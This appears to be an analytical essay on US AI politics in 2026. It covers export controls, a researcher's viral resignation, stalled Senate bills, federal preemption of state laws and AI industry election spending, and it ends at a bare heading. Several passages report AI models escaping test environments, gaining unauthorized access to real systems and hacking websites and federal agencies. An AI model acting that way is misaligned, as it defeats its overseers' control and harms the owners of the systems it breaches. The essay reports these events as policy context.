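On May 21 the accelerationists seemed to have won. They had access to the president, a record of friendly policy and an audience that agreed with them. Yet the order came back in almost the same form, most likely because of Mythos, Anthropic's model. Anthropic had little access because it was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, but Mythos worried Bessent, who did have access. Insiders still had to raise concerns about what new models could do, but those concerns changed which insiders prevailed.

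The government went further that same month, according to 高. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take its two top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner. Accelerationists had objected to a voluntary review because it might turn into a licensing system, and these actions were much closer to licensing than anything in the order.

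The action against Anthropic is ambiguous evidence, because the company was already in a dispute with the administration. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned, in an interview quoted by O'Brien, that officials could "weaponize" their discretion over models against companies such as Anthropic. The limits on OpenAI are harder to explain as a grudge, because OpenAI had supported the order and, according to Semafor, the White House had just approved the company's plan to seek regulation in the states.

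Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, wrote a week before the signing that this administration would not go beyond voluntary measures. The June directive proved them wrong. They also argued that without a settled way to resolve disagreements, policy would depend on whom the president had spoken to last, and this criticism holds up better. Newsom had said something similar about the last person on the call about SB 1047. The government acted against Anthropic's models without published standards, and in the summer five Democratic senators had to write to the White House to ask what the standards were.

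## A viral resignation in September 2026 and what followed

Unlike the people who reportedly swayed Trump over the June 2026 order, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, had no direct access to him. On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was quitting because he believed the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By the next day his posts had more than 100 million views. Dozens of members of Congress responded that week, but by early December Congress had enacted none of the bills they promoted.

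### Why a sudden event can matter

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a subject has a real chance of becoming law when officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. Windows are short, so advocates who start writing a bill after one opens are usually too late. A window can close because officials try to act and fail, or because the news moves on.

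Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm may come, affects a particular place or group most, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill. So the lack of a law three months after an event is weak evidence that the event won't lead to one.

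Coxon's thread fits only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and a senator could read it as soon as anyone else could. But a resignation harms nobody, and other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Events earlier that summer fit better. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

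### What Coxon wrote and how far it traveled

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he left. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

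The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on X that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control.

On September 9 the Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. On September 12, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million views within days. Both figures probably count views, so the number of people was likely well below 100 million. Both are also minimums, so they cannot show how much the thread spread after the first night. Still, the thread had about a hundred times as many views as KQED reported for Andrew Ng's post against SB 1047.

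More senior people had given similar warnings. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Senators held a series of hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, so The News International's claim that Congress ignored Leike and other insiders is too harsh. But Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the reaction to Coxon as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with comments from lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. A proper comparison would need view counts for both threads at the same age, and the coverage of Coxon gives no count for Leike's.

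The News International attributes the difference to Hubinger's quick confirmation. This probably helped, because lawmakers could not easily dismiss the warning as one unhappy employee's complaint. But by September 2026 models had also broken into real systems, and an election was eight weeks away.

### Which responses were about the thread

| Date in 2026 | Response | Connection to the thread |
|---|---|---|
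| September 9 | Senator Bernie Sanders says he will introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence | Direct |
| September 9 | Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, calls for a special session on AI | Direct |
| September 9–10 | Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar talk publicly about a bill they are writing with John Thune, the majority leader | The thread prompted the statements, but the bill came earlier |
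| September 14 | Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Indirect; he was answering industry leaders who wanted regulation |
| September 15 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their 2025 bill | They cited break-ins by AI agents |
| September 16 | David Sacks suggests that the resignation was "orchestrated" | Direct |
| October 4 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | None established |
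| October 5 | The New York City Council questions AI companies | Partial; the speaker invited Coxon, but the council cited break-ins |
| Early November | Trump says he doesn't mind "guardrails" | None established |

### A Senate bill that came before the thread

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most of the members who called for urgent action were Democrats. Congress had not yet returned from its summer break, so many of them responded by posting on X.

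Some accounts credit the thread for the bill with the best chance of passing. The News International wrote that the thread brought Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune together on one bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation largely motivated the bill. The Semafor article LaCasse cites, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), supports a weaker claim. It describes a bill already in the works and lawmakers whom the warnings had "jolted awake".

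The bill was already well advanced by late July, when Thune told Reuters he had spent "quite a while" on it. At the end of that month the three senators were close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions (court orders to stop an activity).

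That dispute also suggests that the bill's toughest provision, a power to stop a company, was under discussion weeks before Coxon posted. In mid-September, senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

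The thread may have sped up the bill for a few days. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now", which is close to Kingdon's phrase. The next day, Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 11, the senators were disagreeing again over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". Two weeks later, Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and January, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

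When Solender wrote on September 11, the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess that would run past Election Day. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of those days for a narrow bill on data centers, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation" with AI rules.

Several members used the attention to promote bills they already had, as Kingdon's theory predicts. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) almost a year earlier. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were promoting a broad AI bill. They had published a draft by June that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan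 AI regulation bill* (2026).

Senator John Kennedy tried a faster route with a kill-switch bill of his own. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Kennedy told Semafor that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and was unlikely even in the lame-duck session after them.

A dramatic warning can also damage a camp's credibility. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined themselves. The same lawmaker supported a proposed select committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn the subject.

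### The president's answer

Trump began his "hoax" post by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, then claimed that President Xi Jinping would do nothing to stand in the way of AI in China. He did not mention Coxon. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the text. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules five days earlier, so the post reads more like a response to the companies than to the thread, although the thread had drawn more attention to their request.

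On the same day, Sacks told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days later he suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The known facts give this little support. Coxon gave up his equity, and his accusation embarrassed Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Allies, companies and senators all had proposals ready within days, which may have looked like planning, but advocates who have waited years for an opportunity would act just as quickly after a resignation that surprised them.

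On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Three weeks earlier he had called the danger a hoax. But by the time of the announcement, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios, and the press had reported that AI agents had entered the systems of several federal agencies. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the task force fits those concerns better than it fits Coxon's fear of extinction.

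Trump's November remarks support the same conclusion. Early that month he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He made these remarks around the time of his talks with Xi in Shenzhen, and diplomacy explains them more easily than a thread posted two months earlier.

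### Ten hours at City Hall

New York City gave Coxon a more direct hearing than Washington did. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify on October 5, along with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the council had called Sam Altman and other chief executives, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent researchers and policy staff. Three of the four agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned of subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours.

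The council was considering a package of AI bills. One, from Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties the city recovers from AI companies. Others would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers in some circumstances, and require outside checks on some systems before deployment in the city.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin credited whistleblowers with alerting the world to the dangers of AI. But the article presents the hearing as a response to the break-ins, and the New York City Council advertised it as the companies' first public testimony under oath "since Recent Incident Reports". The thread therefore probably had more influence on who spoke than on whether the council held a hearing. Coxon still gained a lot, since one viral thread gave a researcher with four months at Anthropic the kind of access that other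 camps had paid lobbyists to get.

### What was binding by early December

| Measure | Did it predate the thread? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Yes, in draft by July | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | Yes | Introduced |
| Sanders's pause and ban | No | Announced on September 9 |
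| New York City AI package | No, as far as is known | Hearing on October 5 |
| New York City ban on surveillance pricing | Unclear | Passed by the council on November 12 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes | Signed |

None of the federal bills had become law. As of its August 3 update, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still pending and that members were looking ahead to the Congress that meets in January.

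The two California laws were binding, but legislators had passed them before their session ended on August 31, so Coxon's thread cannot have influenced the text. It may have drawn more attention to the signings. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

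*Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that New York's pricing ban covers companies that use personal data to set individual prices, and that companies such as Uber opposed it. The ban addresses none of Coxon's concerns. The mayor normally has 30 days after a council vote to sign or veto a bill, so the ban may not have been law by early December.

### Other causes in the same weeks

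The break-ins are the strongest rival explanation for what followed the resignation. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley was also planning a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sent Altman 16 questions about it. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act, and asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits and protection for stricter state laws.

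AI companies were also lobbying. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had been promoting its own framework for months and had turned it into a draft bill for a few offices. He said the bill did not include ideas from a recent essay on pacing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they were too new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's statement.

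Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in mid-October. Advocates in the AI Safety camp said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and within days the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is the clearest case that autumn of online criticism leading to a promised change in a proposed law. But the company markets itself on safety and employs people who read those critics, and the bill was only a proposal.

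The election gave members of Congress a reason to sound concerned, since polls showed wide support for regulation, but it also took away the working days they needed to pass anything. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a job for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

Better evidence could separate these causes. If the Senate negotiators' drafts from July and late September became public, readers could check whether any provision changed in the direction Coxon wanted. A researcher could also count members' posts about AI each day from July onward and record whether each mentioned Coxon, the break-ins or neither. If the break-ins caused most of the increase in posts, it should have begun in July, though the summer recess might have delayed it.

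Comparing senators would help measure the election's effect, because only about a third of Senate seats are on the ballot in any one election. If campaigning drove the statements, senators facing voters in November should have spoken up more than same-party colleagues who were not. Legislatures abroad offer another test, because their members saw the same thread and the same news of break-ins on the same days, but most had no election that autumn. Canada's AI minister, for instance, commented publicly on the resignation.

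## The fight over state AI laws, from Congress to the 2026 midterms

The Senate bill that stalled after Coxon's resignation would also have overridden state AI laws. The Tech Right has wanted this since early 2025, and the president and more than $100 million in political money have backed it. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed such an override. This is the strongest AI case for the view that a large, angry crowd can change what a legislature does, though the crowd included governors and state attorneys general as well as people posting online.

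### Why losers want a bigger fight

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the result of a conflict depends on how many people get involved. When two people fight in the street, the bystanders outnumber them and can decide who wins, so the weaker fighter has every reason to call for help, while the stronger one wants the crowd to stay out. Similarly, a company that is getting its way in a legislative committee prefers that nobody hears about it, while its opponents call reporters.

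Newcomers to a fight bring their own aims and may change what it is about. The sides can also move the fight to another level of government, as with preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies faced bills in dozens of statehouses at once, and one federal decision could end all of those fights.

The best-known online example is the defeat of two US copyright bills in January 2012. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let the Justice Department ask courts to make American companies cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film studios and record companies supported the bills, and a Senate committee had approved PIPA unanimously. On January 18, Wikipedia blacked out its English edition for a day, and Google collected about seven million signatures against the bills. According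 to the news organization ProPublica, the number of members of Congress publicly supporting the bills fell from 80 to 65 in about a day, while the number opposing them rose from 31 to 101. Two days after the blackout, congressional leaders postponed both bills, and Congress never revived them.

A week later, the EU and 22 of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on fake goods and copyright that governments had negotiated largely in secret. Protests began in Poland and spread across Europe, and a petition against the treaty gathered more than two million signatures. In July the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

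The protesters against SOPA and ACTA only had to stop a measure. Wikipedia editors, Google and civil liberties groups could all oppose SOPA despite disagreeing about what copyright law should be. The European Parliament could only accept or reject ACTA, not amend it. People who want a new law have to agree on a text and get it past everyone who can block it, as SB 1047's supporters found.

Online campaigns have sometimes helped create rules. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission received nearly four million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It adopted strong rules in February 2015, but only after President Obama had publicly asked for them. New commissioners repealed the rules in 2017.

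Protest can also fail to stop a law. In 2019 the European Parliament passed a copyright directive even though more than five million people had signed a petition against it. SOPA and ACTA are famous partly because the protesters won, so a forecaster who studies only those two cases will overrate protest. The SOPA protesters also had unusual allies. Some of the world's most visited websites told their users about the bill, and those companies had been lobbying against it for months.

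### The ban that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws to the federal budget bill. They were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. This was the easiest route available, and it kept the fight small because few people look for AI policy in a budget bill of about a thousand pages. The bill passed the House by one vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later admitted that she had voted for it without knowing about the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

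Once people noticed the ban, groups that rarely work together opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote against it, as did more than 260 state legislators and, in late June, 17 Republican governors. Unions, child safety groups, musicians and AI safety groups joined them, and Steve Bannon attacked the ban on his podcast. Many of these opponents cared little about AI in general. Governors objected to losing power, and musicians wanted to keep state laws against AI copies of their voices.

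In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, because provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect the budget. Republicans held 53 seats and the vote on the whole bill was close, so a few Republican defectors could sink the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state whose law protects musicians' voices, was the most important defector. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. Child safety groups and Bannon's allies attacked the deal, and she abandoned it the next day. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on July 1, with Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

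Senators opposed the ban less than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to remove it once he could no longer save it, and most Republican senators had been ready to pass a bill that contained it. The ban failed because Blackburn and a few others changed their minds in the last two days.

Online attention deserves some of the credit. The ban had gone through the House almost unnoticed, and Blackburn's reversal followed loud criticism from her own side, which fits the finding that members of Congress follow their party's active supporters. But the letters from governors and attorneys general might have been enough without the online attention. Those officials could reach senators directly and had a legal interest in the outcome, and nobody has measured how many posts about the ban senators' offices saw.

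### A president tries without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators left the language out in early December.

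On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject instead. A president can't cancel a state law by signature. Congress can override one, or a court can strike it down because it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. So Trump directed officials to put pressure on states:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
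- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways that existing federal powers might override state rules.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, but leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

States kept legislating, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month. The White House then pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia made the pressure part of his campaign for the state Senate, criticized "tech oligarch" money, and won his race. The privacy group EPIC has contested each step the administration has taken to preempt state AI laws since the order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends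 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November. Colorado's AI law has become the main test in court, according to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would suspend state laws on AI development, a narrower target than the ban of 2025, and require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year.

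The shorter, narrower version still did not win over opponents. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep varying but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. That would still require Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so neither side can easily pass the law it wants.

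### Three sets of political money

After its defeat in the Senate, the Tech Right tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the 99–1 vote. Its backers want one national framework in place of state rules, arguing that 50 different regimes would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies in both parties.

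| | Leading the Future | Public First | The populist groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | Tech Right | AI Safety | AI Populists |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit; smaller gifts from Anthropic's chief executive and staff | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
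| Aim | One light federal law that overrides the states | Binding rules for companies building the most capable models, with support in both parties | Make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who takes it |
| Committees | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |

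The table's list of funders and committees comes from Gage, whose own sympathies are closest to the populists. Public First did more than its rival to court Republicans on regulation. In July, its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

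Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), but the rule is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by August, half of it from other donors, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). If Anthropic's half pays for research and education, the nonprofit can spend more of the other half on campaigns. In one quarter, it gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

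Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal rules.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI money in the 2026 elections run from $21 million to $250 million. Most are compatible because they count different things. The main difference is whether they count money donors gave or money committees spent on independent expenditures, meaning advertising and other campaigning for or against a candidate that isn't coordinated with any candidate. The table below also includes figures from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), an NPR story carried by the Ohio station WYSU (2026), and a tally by the writer Molly White, quoted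 in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, by late September |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |
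| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, in federal filings up to November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | What the two largest networks spent in primaries |
| $43.3 million | WYSU | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races by mid-2026 |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | What the two largest networks spent for and against Bores |

The $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, which sorts committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The AI Safety and populist groups, which wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million of it on candidates, about 60% more than the Tech Right's $27.9 million. But Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million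 unspent. Part of the rest probably paid for issue advertising by its nonprofit, which the tracker leaves out.

The $63 million figure for Public First exceeds the tracker's total for the AI Safety and populist groups combined. It must therefore include something besides independent expenditures, most likely spending by the nonprofit, so it can't be added to the $72.3 million.

The $250 million in the title of White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) combines spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million in White's tracker.

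Even the $72.3 million AI total is only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups reported spending on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). A small share can still matter if a group concentrates it on a few races, as AI groups did in one Manhattan primary.

### One primary and its lessons

Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to stop Bores, a state legislator with a technical bill, and its attack brought him national attention. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, or $13 million, according to Chenoweth. Rogelberg (2026) gives $27 million for both sides, a total that may include allied groups.

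Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to rebuke both AI camps. Leading the Future could claim a win over Bores, but Lasher agreed with him on much of AI safety, and Public First had outspent Leading the Future. The result is therefore poor evidence that money defeated an AI safety advocate or that it could elect one.

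Schattschneider's theory suggests that Leading the Future's attack on Bores was a mistake even though he lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". In Encode's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which cosponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, argued that the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it without scaring politicians. Calvin is an opponent with reason to say so, but the network's later behavior fits the idea that it had become more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

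Backing safe candidates makes a network look more successful than it is. A network that supports 30 candidates who are certain to win and 10 in close races can lose eight of the close races and still announce an 80% win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern in Fairshake's claimed 92% success rate. Fairshake won every race in which its candidate was a favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

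### Results by network

The table covers the competitive or closely watched races that Gage lists, not the safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed | Candidates it opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost | Bores lost his primary |
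| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost; Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) won | Gabe Evans (Colorado) lost to Rutinel |
| Tomorrow Together | | | All six lost, including Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas) |
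| Guardrails Alliance | Abdul El-Sayed (Michigan, Senate) won | | All five lost, including Husted, Flint and Buckhout |

Graham drew the largest spending in the general election. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on her according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the tracker. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," defeated her. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, attributed the support for Graham more to the industry's shortage of allies than to her record on AI.

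Some entries would change under different counting rules. Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on Buckhout in her primary, which she won, so White lists that race among the mixed results, while Gage counts it as a loss in the general election. Public First also spent on Marques in the primary. The populists' "11 for 11" record counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him, so the groups targeted ten people.

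Three state legislators who had written contested AI laws ran for Congress. Bores lost, but Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat, and Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican. Wiener and Rutinel will now be able to vote on whether federal law should override laws they wrote.

### Money, AI or the national swing

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine, so almost any group that opposed Republicans in close races could claim success.

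Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Leading the Future and Public First backed five Democrats, all of whom won, and eight Republicans, seven of whom lost. It made little difference whether the Republicans' money came from accelerationists or safety advocates. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the accelerationists' Democrat beat the safety network's Republican. If voters rewarded support for AI regulation, the opposite result would have been more likely.

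The populists' perfect record is also less surprising than it looks, because nine of their ten targets were Republicans. If the swing alone gave each of the nine a 90% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because one national swing affects every race. The groups also chose many of their targets late in the campaign, when polls already showed who was vulnerable. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Marshall on October 23. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one Los Angeles race is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

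AI may still have been part of the swing. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on how they voted. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against tech companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win Congress. Smith, however, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Naming a subject in an exit poll also invites people to agree that it matters, and this poll combined AI with data centers. Many of the 56% would have voted the same way anyway.

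Once counties publish final results, researchers could run better tests. They could compare Graham's share of the vote with that of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot, who faced the same national mood but didn't have the nickname. They could also compare Republicans whom populist groups attacked with similar Republicans in similar districts whom nobody attacked.

The networks' accounts of the results don't mention the swing. Leading the Future promised a "multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would show who cared. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might", and his network called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but said little about the defeat of most of the Republicans it had backed. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped to fund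 Leading the Future, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His statement is the most credible of these because it went against his side's interest.

### The data center votes

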